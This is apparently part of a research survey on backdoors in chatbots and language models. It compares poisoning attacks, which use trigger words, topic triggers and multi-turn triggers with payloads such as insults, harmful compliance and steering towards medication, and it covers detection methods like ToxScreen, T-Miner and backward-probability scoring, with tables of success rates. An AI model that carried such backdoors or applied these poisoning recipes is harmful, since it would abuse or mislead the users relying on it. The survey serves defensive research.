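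A probe can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, so it can't show that a model is free of backdoors before release. It also needs access to the model's internal activations in every conversation. As with the detectors of manipulative replies, false alarms could outnumber correct ones if triggered conversations are very rare.

Internal features that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that produce the reply. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German when triggered. It reports that some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

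### What ToxScreen detects

Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen collection has no "I hate you" model. Its backdoors make models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous requests as safe, give harshly negative answers, or speak negatively about one person. The defender in these tests has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

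The simplest method was a token look-up. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

That test is generous, because the trigger was certain to be on the list and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. It also requires generating about 3.6 million replies per model. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one and instead produced general jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor.

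Jailbreaks also make the look-up less reliable. In one Llama model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the planted trigger worked 97% of the time, but the median random candidate also worked 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label dangerous requests as safe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues reasonably argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, but that doesn't identify a backdoor.

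To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measure how strongly changes to the input affect the link between the model's parameters and a behaviour such as refusal. Let $\sigma(x)$ be that strength for a prompt $x$, and let $x_c$ be the same prompt with candidate $c$ added:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma(x_c)}{\sigma(x)}$$

If a trigger bypasses the usual refusal mechanism, the link should weaken and the ratio should fall. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the researchers may have adjusted it after seeing the results. The cut-off needs to be tested on new models.

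ToxScreen also shows that a trigger based on meaning can spread to related names. The researchers trained one model with various ways of referring to Joe Biden as the trigger, and phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama then set off the payload up to 97% of the time. This makes the backdoor easier to find, since a defender can set it off with a related name. The backdoor that makes a model negative about one person is harder to find, because the payload is a judgement of that person and appears only when the prompt is about them. Hughes and colleagues think a search over tokens would miss it unless the defender already suspects the right target.

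### Topic triggers and conversations

The methods differ most in what they ask of a defender and in whether anyone has tried them on triggers other than fixed strings.

| Method | What the defender must have | Tested on topics or meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery by leakage | The suspect's weights | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect's weights, a clean anchor, ordinary prompts and a broad test set | Yes |
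| Comparison of parameters | Weights of the suspect and its base model | Yes |
| Comparison of token probabilities | Outputs of the suspect and its base model, ordinary text | Yes |
| Unlearning a known trigger | A model that can be retrained, one known trigger, clean text | No |
| Token look-up in ToxScreen | The suspect's weights, the feared behaviour, test prompts and a list of candidates | In part, through related names |

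None of these studies tested a trigger spread over several messages. The leakage scanner would have particular trouble detecting a pair of topics, because it looks for recurring strings and tests each one in front of a single question. A token look-up would have to test combinations, and 24,000 candidates make 576 million ordered pairs.

Topic triggers are hard to find even within one message. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that sets it off. The method looks for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the action, then interprets them. It recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

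Comparing parameters might carry over better to conversations, since it searches for the payload and doesn't need the trigger. It detected harmful compliance partly through refusal words such as "illegal" and "unethical". In one of the two versions of that test, however, those words ranked just as highly for a control model trained on the same prompts without a backdoor, so they showed only that the model had been trained on refusals.

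Activation-matched fine-tuning could also work if the defender scored whole conversations. Pairing each of the 518 prompt groups with every other one, in both orders, gives 267,806 combinations. Scoring them all may be feasible, because the method reads the model's activity at the end of a prompt without generating a reply. But the copy would first have to learn how the suspect handles ordinary conversations with several turns, or every change of subject might look unusual.

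## How dialogue backdoors differ from those in text classification

Most backdoor attacks and defences for language models target text classification, according to a survey by Cheng and colleagues. They suggest that a model may learn to link a trigger to a label more easily than to a piece of text. Weeks and colleagues concluded that chatbots are harder to backdoor than classifiers. But in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Yang, Hao and Lin seem to argue that the chat format makes models more vulnerable.

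### A film review and an insult

In *T-Miner*, Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) backdoored 240 text classifiers, including 40 that sort film reviews into positive and negative. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker picks some training reviews at random, inserts a short trigger such as the word "screenplay" into each, and labels them all positive. In the paper's example, the trained classifier labels a scathing review negative with 91% confidence, but labels it positive with 95% confidence when "screenplay" is inserted.

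Weeks and colleagues' attack on the chatbot BART also uses a one-word trigger, but the payload is an insult. Someone poisoning a text classifier can edit both a review and its label, so the trigger appears in training just as it will in use. In the chatbot attack, the attacker controls only the user's messages, so an ordinary reply from the chatbot always comes between the trigger and the insult in the training data. For the attack to work, the retrained chatbot has to respond to the trigger with abuse immediately, a sequence that never appeared in the poisoned examples.

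The chatbot also has more to learn. A classifier gets the best possible score on the poisoned reviews, zero, by giving the label "positive" a probability of 1 whenever the trigger is present. Suppose a chatbot's poisoned examples contain $K$ different insults, all equally common and unrelated to the conversation. The chatbot can't know which insult comes next, so its best average score per reply is

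$$-\log K$$

The highest average log-probability a chatbot can assign to the toxic replies is zero if they all repeat one insult, but about −6.9 if they are spread evenly over 1,000 insults. The chatbot can still learn to be abusive in the second case, but it has to raise the probability of many different replies, each of which remains unlikely by itself.

Classifiers and chatbots also turn probabilities into outputs differently. A classifier normally outputs its most probable label, so with two labels the attack succeeds whenever the wrong label's probability exceeds 50%. A chatbot usually samples its reply at random, according to each reply's probability. If the trigger raises the probability of the payload from 5% to 60% in every test case, the attack success rate is 100% for the classifier but about 60% for the chatbot. This could explain some of the difference between published success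 rates.

### Poisoning translation and dialogue

Classifiers and chatbots differ in many ways, so it is useful to compare two kinds of text generation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, planted backdoors in translation and dialogue models that shared the same basic network design. Good translations of a sentence should mean much the same thing, but a message can have many acceptable replies with quite different meanings.

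For dialogue, Sun and colleagues searched a large collection of film and television subtitles for messages with several recorded replies, at least one of which contained a word from a hate-speech dictionary. They made two training pairs from each message, one with the original message and an inoffensive reply, and the other with a message containing the trigger and an offensive reply. The training data contained 134,436 different offensive replies, whereas the payload for translation was always the same four-word output.

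They tried four kinds of attack:

- **Inserted word:** a rare word at a random position in the message.
- **Syntax:** a particular sentence structure.
- **Synonyms:** a learned combination of substituted words.
- **No added trigger:** ordinary sentences close in meaning to the one that the attacker wants to affect.

The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text, in this case the attacker's intended output. The percentages are the amount of poisoned data relative to clean data, and the translation results are for the larger of two English–German datasets.

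| Attack | Translation, 1% | Translation, 50% | Dialogue, 1% | Dialogue, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 97.1 | 99.9 | 0.27 | 4.13 |
| Syntax | 94.5 | 99.8 | 0.23 | 3.94 |
| Synonyms | 94.3 | 99.7 | 0.18 | 3.85 |
| No added trigger | 93.2 | 99.6 | 0.20 | 3.46 |

The dialogue attack's very low score may understate its success, because the score depends on the words a reply shares with the recorded one. Even the unpoisoned dialogue model scored only 1.86 on ordinary replies, because a good reply may share no words with the recorded reply. An insult would also score zero if it shared no words with the insult in the test data. Sun and colleagues didn't measure how often the replies were offensive, so their experiment gives no attack success rate for dialogue comparable to those of the other studies.

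The comparison also changes both the task and the variety of the payload. Testing a dialogue model with one fixed payload would have separated their effects. Chen and colleagues used such a payload, a spam sentence, which appeared in at least 96% of triggered conversations when 2% of the data was poisoned. This suggests that the variety of the payload accounts for much of the difference in BLEU.

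The dialogue model also lost more of its normal performance than the translation model. With the largest amount of poisoned data and an inserted word as the trigger, its BLEU score on clean messages fell from 1.86 to 1.25, while the translation model's fell from 27.3 to 27.0. The drop could mean that offensive replies had spread to messages without the trigger, but BLEU doesn't measure whether replies are offensive.

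### When a changed output is a warning

Sun and colleagues then tried to detect poisoned messages while the model was in use. One method deletes each word in turn and checks how much the meaning of the output changes:

$$\text{score}(x)=\max_i\ D\big(f(x),\,f(x\setminus x_i)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for message $x$, $x\setminus x_i$ is the message without word $i$, and $D$ measures the difference in meaning between two outputs. If deleting one small word completely changes a translation, the word was probably a trigger. A similar method rewords the whole message instead, which suits triggers that don't depend on a single word.

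This reasoning fails in dialogue. Sun and colleagues describe a chatbot that answered "David" when asked its name, but "John" when the question used "what is" instead of "what's". Both answers are acceptable and nobody had poisoned the question, but the change in the answer's meaning would make the question look suspicious.

Their solution is to check how well the reply predicts the message. They train a second model on clean data with messages and replies swapped, so that it estimates $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of message $x$ given reply $y$. The suspicion score is

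$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\,\Big|\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x'\mid y')\Big|$$

where $x'$ is the altered message, $y'$ is the reply to it, and $|x|$ is the length of the original message. "David" and "John" both suggest that someone asked for a name, so the two probabilities should be similar. An insult set off by a trigger should reveal much less about the message.

Suppose a four-word question has a log-probability of −8 given its reply, and a reworded version has one of −8.8 given a different reply. The score is 0.8/4, or 0.2. A five-word message with a trigger might have a log-probability of −23 given an insulting reply, and −8 once the trigger and the insult are removed. Its score is 15/5, or 3.

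The next table shows how well each method worked on models trained with the largest amount of poisoned data. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of clean messages wrongly flagged and the second is the percentage of poisoned messages caught.

| Attack | Deletion, translation | Deletion, dialogue | Rewording, translation | Rewording, dialogue | Backward probability, translation | Backward probability, dialogue |
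|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 4 / 98 | 21 / 96 | 3 / 98 | 18 / 93 | 2 / 98 | 2 / 97 |
| Syntax | 38 / 57 | 34 / 61 | 5 / 95 | 15 / 83 | 3 / 95 | 4 / 3 |
| Synonyms | 28 / 65 | 34 / 68 | 19 / 82 | 25 / 80 | 4 / 93 | 5 / 93 |
| No added trigger | 48 / 52 | 45 / 52 | 35 / 72 | 28 / 69 | 14 / 90 | 17 / 86 |

The 3% detection rate for the syntax trigger in dialogue is probably a misprint for a much higher figure, because the defence reduced the attack's BLEU score from 3.94 to 0.44, about the same as for the triggers the defence caught more than 90% of the time.

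The effect of having many acceptable replies is clearest when the trigger is an inserted word. The deletion method then caught nearly all the poisoned messages in both dialogue and translation, but it wrongly flagged 21% of clean messages in dialogue, compared with 4% in translation. Backward probability reduced false alarms in dialogue to 2%. Reply variety doesn't explain everything, because the deletion and rewording methods performed about as badly in translation as in dialogue when the attack had no added trigger.

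It is also unclear how much of backward probability's success comes from the reply. A rare trigger word makes the message improbable whatever the reply is, so deleting that word would change the score even if the reply stayed the same. ONION, which looks for improbable words and ignores the reply, did almost as well against inserted words in dialogue, catching 94% of poisoned messages and wrongly flagging 3% of clean ones. ONION did poorly against the other triggers, so they are a better test of how much the reply contributes.

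The offensive replies in the training data were genuine replies to the same messages, so many of them should have fitted reasonably well. The reverse model may have given them low backward probabilities partly because it was trained only on clean pairs. A polite payload could be harder to catch. If a counselling client describes despair and the chatbot suggests medication, the suggestion fits the message well, so its backward probability might look normal.

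Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds for flagging a message on development data that included poisoned examples. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. The clean test messages averaged only about six words. In a 200-word conversation, the difference of 15 in the example above would give a score of only 0.075, too low for a threshold set on short messages to flag.

### What each defender can inspect

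A classifier's possible payloads are its labels, so they are easy to list. Two labels allow only two kinds of flip, and four labels allow 12. Azizi and colleagues' detector, T-Miner, relies on this. For a given pair of labels, it trains a generator to add words to nonsense text until the suspect classifier switches from one label to the other. It keeps additions that change the label of at least 60% of the test texts, then checks whether the classifier's internal activity for any of them stands out from its activity for other phrases.

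T-Miner detected all 240 backdoored classifiers and wrongly flagged 3 of 240 clean ones. (The paper reports 98.75% accuracy, but these counts give 99.4%.) It recovered every one-word trigger but none of the four-word triggers in full. All three false alarms were restaurant-review classifiers, which labelled almost any text positive when it included certain combinations of very positive words, such as "delicious wonderful perfect". Those words were so common in positive reviews that they worked much like a planted trigger.

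A defender can't list a chatbot's possible replies the way they can list a classifier's labels. To adapt T-Miner, they would first have to choose which behaviour to look for, as the defender does in Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen tests, and the search would then find only that behaviour.

A toxicity filter can spot an abusive payload without knowing the trigger, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage compared with one who targets a sentiment classifier. The label "positive" is normal on its own and looks wrong only when paired with a scathing review. A filter can also block an insult after the chatbot generates it, but blocking the label "positive" would make the classifier useless.

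The toxicity filter is also a text classifier, so an attacker could backdoor it too. In one of Azizi and colleagues' tests, a trigger phrase made classifiers label hate speech as acceptable 99.57% of the time. A developer who uses a toxicity classifier from an unknown source could therefore let through the messages it was meant to remove.

Dialogue models also have more text to check for triggers, because a chatbot's input includes the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues put the trigger in a chatbot's earlier reply and tested three defences that look for triggers in the user's input. Back-translation, which translates text into another language and back, was the most effective at a poisoning rate of 5%. Attack success rates were still between 71% and 97%, compared with 84% to 100% without a defence. Each figure covers only a few dozen conversations, so some of the difference may be chance.

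Long inputs also make word-by-word checks require a lot of computation. The computation needed for Tong and colleagues' decayed contrastive decoding grows in proportion to the length of the reply rather than the input, according to *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the published version of their study of paired triggers.

### Are chatbots harder or easier to backdoor?

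Weeks and colleagues claim that chatbots are harder to backdoor than text classifiers, based on results at an injection rate of 10%. The trigger made BART abusive 74.82% of the time with varied insults, and BlenderBot 70.58% of the time with repetitive ones. They compare these rates with a success rate of over 99% for Azizi and colleagues' classifiers. That figure is correct for four of the five datasets, but the rate for film reviews was 97.82%.

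The success rate of backdoors in text classifiers is a poor baseline for judging how hard it is to backdoor a dialogue model. Azizi and colleagues needed working backdoors to test their detector, so they raised the injection rate until nearly 100% of attacks succeeded. Weeks and colleagues tried a fixed range of injection rates and reported the failures too.

The injection rates for classifiers and chatbots also measure different things. A 10% rate means one training text in ten for the classifiers but one conversation in ten for the chatbots, which gives only about 4% of the chatbots' training pairs a toxic reply. At a 30% rate, about 12% of those pairs have a toxic reply, which is closer to the classifiers' 10%. BART was then abusive 89.62% of the time with varied insults and 97.02% with repetitive ones, so most of the gap between chatbots and classifiers disappears.

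Comparing the number of poisoned examples instead of their share suggests that the chatbot was harder to backdoor than the film-review classifiers. The classifiers trained on roughly 11,800 reviews, of which about 1,200 contained the trigger. At an injection rate of 10%, BART's training set contained about 2,400 toxic replies, twice as many, yet the attack worked less often. The number is relevant because Souly and colleagues found that it can matter much more than the share. However, the networks and training procedures were too different for either comparison to be conclusive.

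Scoring errors explain little of the gap. The toxicity classifier caught about 97% of the attackers' own messages. If it caught the same share of BART's abusive replies, the true success rate would be 74.82/0.97, or about 77%.

The payload and the model matter much more. At an injection rate of 10%, switching from varied to repetitive insults raised BlenderBot's attack success rate more than tenfold, but BART's by less than 7 percentage points. Of all the comparisons in these studies, this one comes closest to changing a single factor, since the victim model and the attack stayed the same. However, the two sets of insults came from different toxic chatbots and may have differed in more than repetition. Varied insults worked far better on BART than on BlenderBot, but the two models differ in several ways.

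Nobody has measured the effect of controlling only one side of the conversation. Weeks and colleagues' attacker had to leave a message between the trigger and the insult, which may have weakened the link between them. Researchers could test this directly by training the same chatbot on the same insults with and without that message. Other studies let the attacker write both sides and often report higher success rates, but they also use different triggers, payloads and models.

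Yang, Hao and Lin claim that a conversation offers a larger choice of triggers, but they don't compare chat models with classifiers. Their attack's success rates of 76% to 94% are still lower than Azizi and colleagues' rates for classifiers.

A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests may require it to learn less than one that makes it abusive. The first mainly has to switch off refusals, whereas the second has to make the model produce hostility that the user never asked for.

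The two claims are compatible, because a conversation can offer many more possible triggers than a single text even if each backdoor takes more poisoned data to plant. None of these studies trained the same model as both a classifier and a chatbot, with the same trigger and number of poisoned examples, which would be necessary to test whether dialogue itself makes backdoors harder to plant.

### The experiments side by side

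The table lists the main experiments, with the classifiers in the first row. All success and false activation figures are percentages. They can't be used to rank the attacks, because the studies count successes differently and express poisoning rates in different units. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Study | Who supplies the data | Trigger and payload | Poisoning rate and model | Attack success | False activation | Best tested defence |
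|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | Attacker who edits texts and labels | Phrase of one to four words; wrong label | 10% of texts; five kinds of classifier | 97.8–99.8 | – | T-Miner detected all 240 backdoored models |
| Sun and colleagues, dialogue | Attacker who edits messages and replies | Inserted word; varied offensive replies | Poison equal to 1–50% of the clean data; Transformer | – | – | Backward probability caught 97% of poisoned messages |
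| Weeks and colleagues | Malicious users, writing one side | Rare word; abuse | 10% of conversations; BART and BlenderBot | BART 75–82; BlenderBot 6–71 | 0.2–1.3 | Optimus cut disguised abuse on BART from 62.18 to 0.04 |
| Souly and colleagues, chat fine-tuning | Attacker who adds examples | Three-word phrase; harmful compliance | About 20 of 100,000 examples; Llama-3.1-8B | About 50 | 7 for a similar phrase, in a model with more poison | Later clean training nearly removed it when all the poison came first |
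| Yan and colleagues | Attacker who adds examples | One politician as topic; negative replies | 0.5–1% of examples; Alpaca | 44.5 | Rise of up to 1.5 points for other politicians | Clean examples on the topic cut it to 13.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Attacker who publishes text that developers collect | Interjection in every user message; fixed spam sentence | 2% of conversations; four small models | At least 96 | – | Word deletion found the trigger at most 5.95% of the time |
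| Tong and colleagues | Attacker who edits both sides | Two rare strings in two messages; fixed refusal | 5% of conversations; Mistral and Llama 3 | Mistral 99; Llama 75 | With one string: Mistral up to 3; Llama up to 38 | Mistral: ONION, 1.7; Llama: decayed contrastive decoding, 17 |
| Yang, Hao and Lin | Attacker who trains and releases the model | Two topics in different turns; harmful compliance | About 8% of conversations; TinyLlama, Vicuna and Llama-3.1 | 76–94 | 4–12 with one topic | CleanGen cut it from 65 to 2 on Vicuna |
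| Zhang and colleagues | Attacker who writes both sides | Word in the chatbot's own reply; harmful compliance | 5% of examples; four models | 84–100 once the word appeared | 0–17 when the word failed to appear | Back-translation, 71–97 |
| Xia, Shang and Zhang, one reply | Two colluding contributors | Phrase of despair; named antidepressant | 0.5–0.6% of rounds; Llama 3 and Qwen2 | 82–92 | Below 0.5 | Reinforcement learning cut it from 84 to 51 on Llama 3 |
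| Xia, Shang and Zhang, three replies | As above | Same phrase; gradual push to a named drug | 1.6–1.7% of rounds; same models | 57–66 | Almost 0 | Reinforcement learning cut it from 66 to 49 on Llama 3 |
| Xia, Shang and Zhang, open-ended | As above | Same phrase; repeated steering towards treatment | 7.8–8.7% of rounds; same models | 75–93, against 43–67 for clean models | 1.4–2.3 | Reinforcement learning cut it from 87 to 77 on Llama 3 |
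| "I hate you" models, later replication | Researchers who control training | Marker string; repeated hateful sentence | Half of examples; Llama 8B and 70B | 100 | – | Training on pirate-style answers removed it from three of five models |
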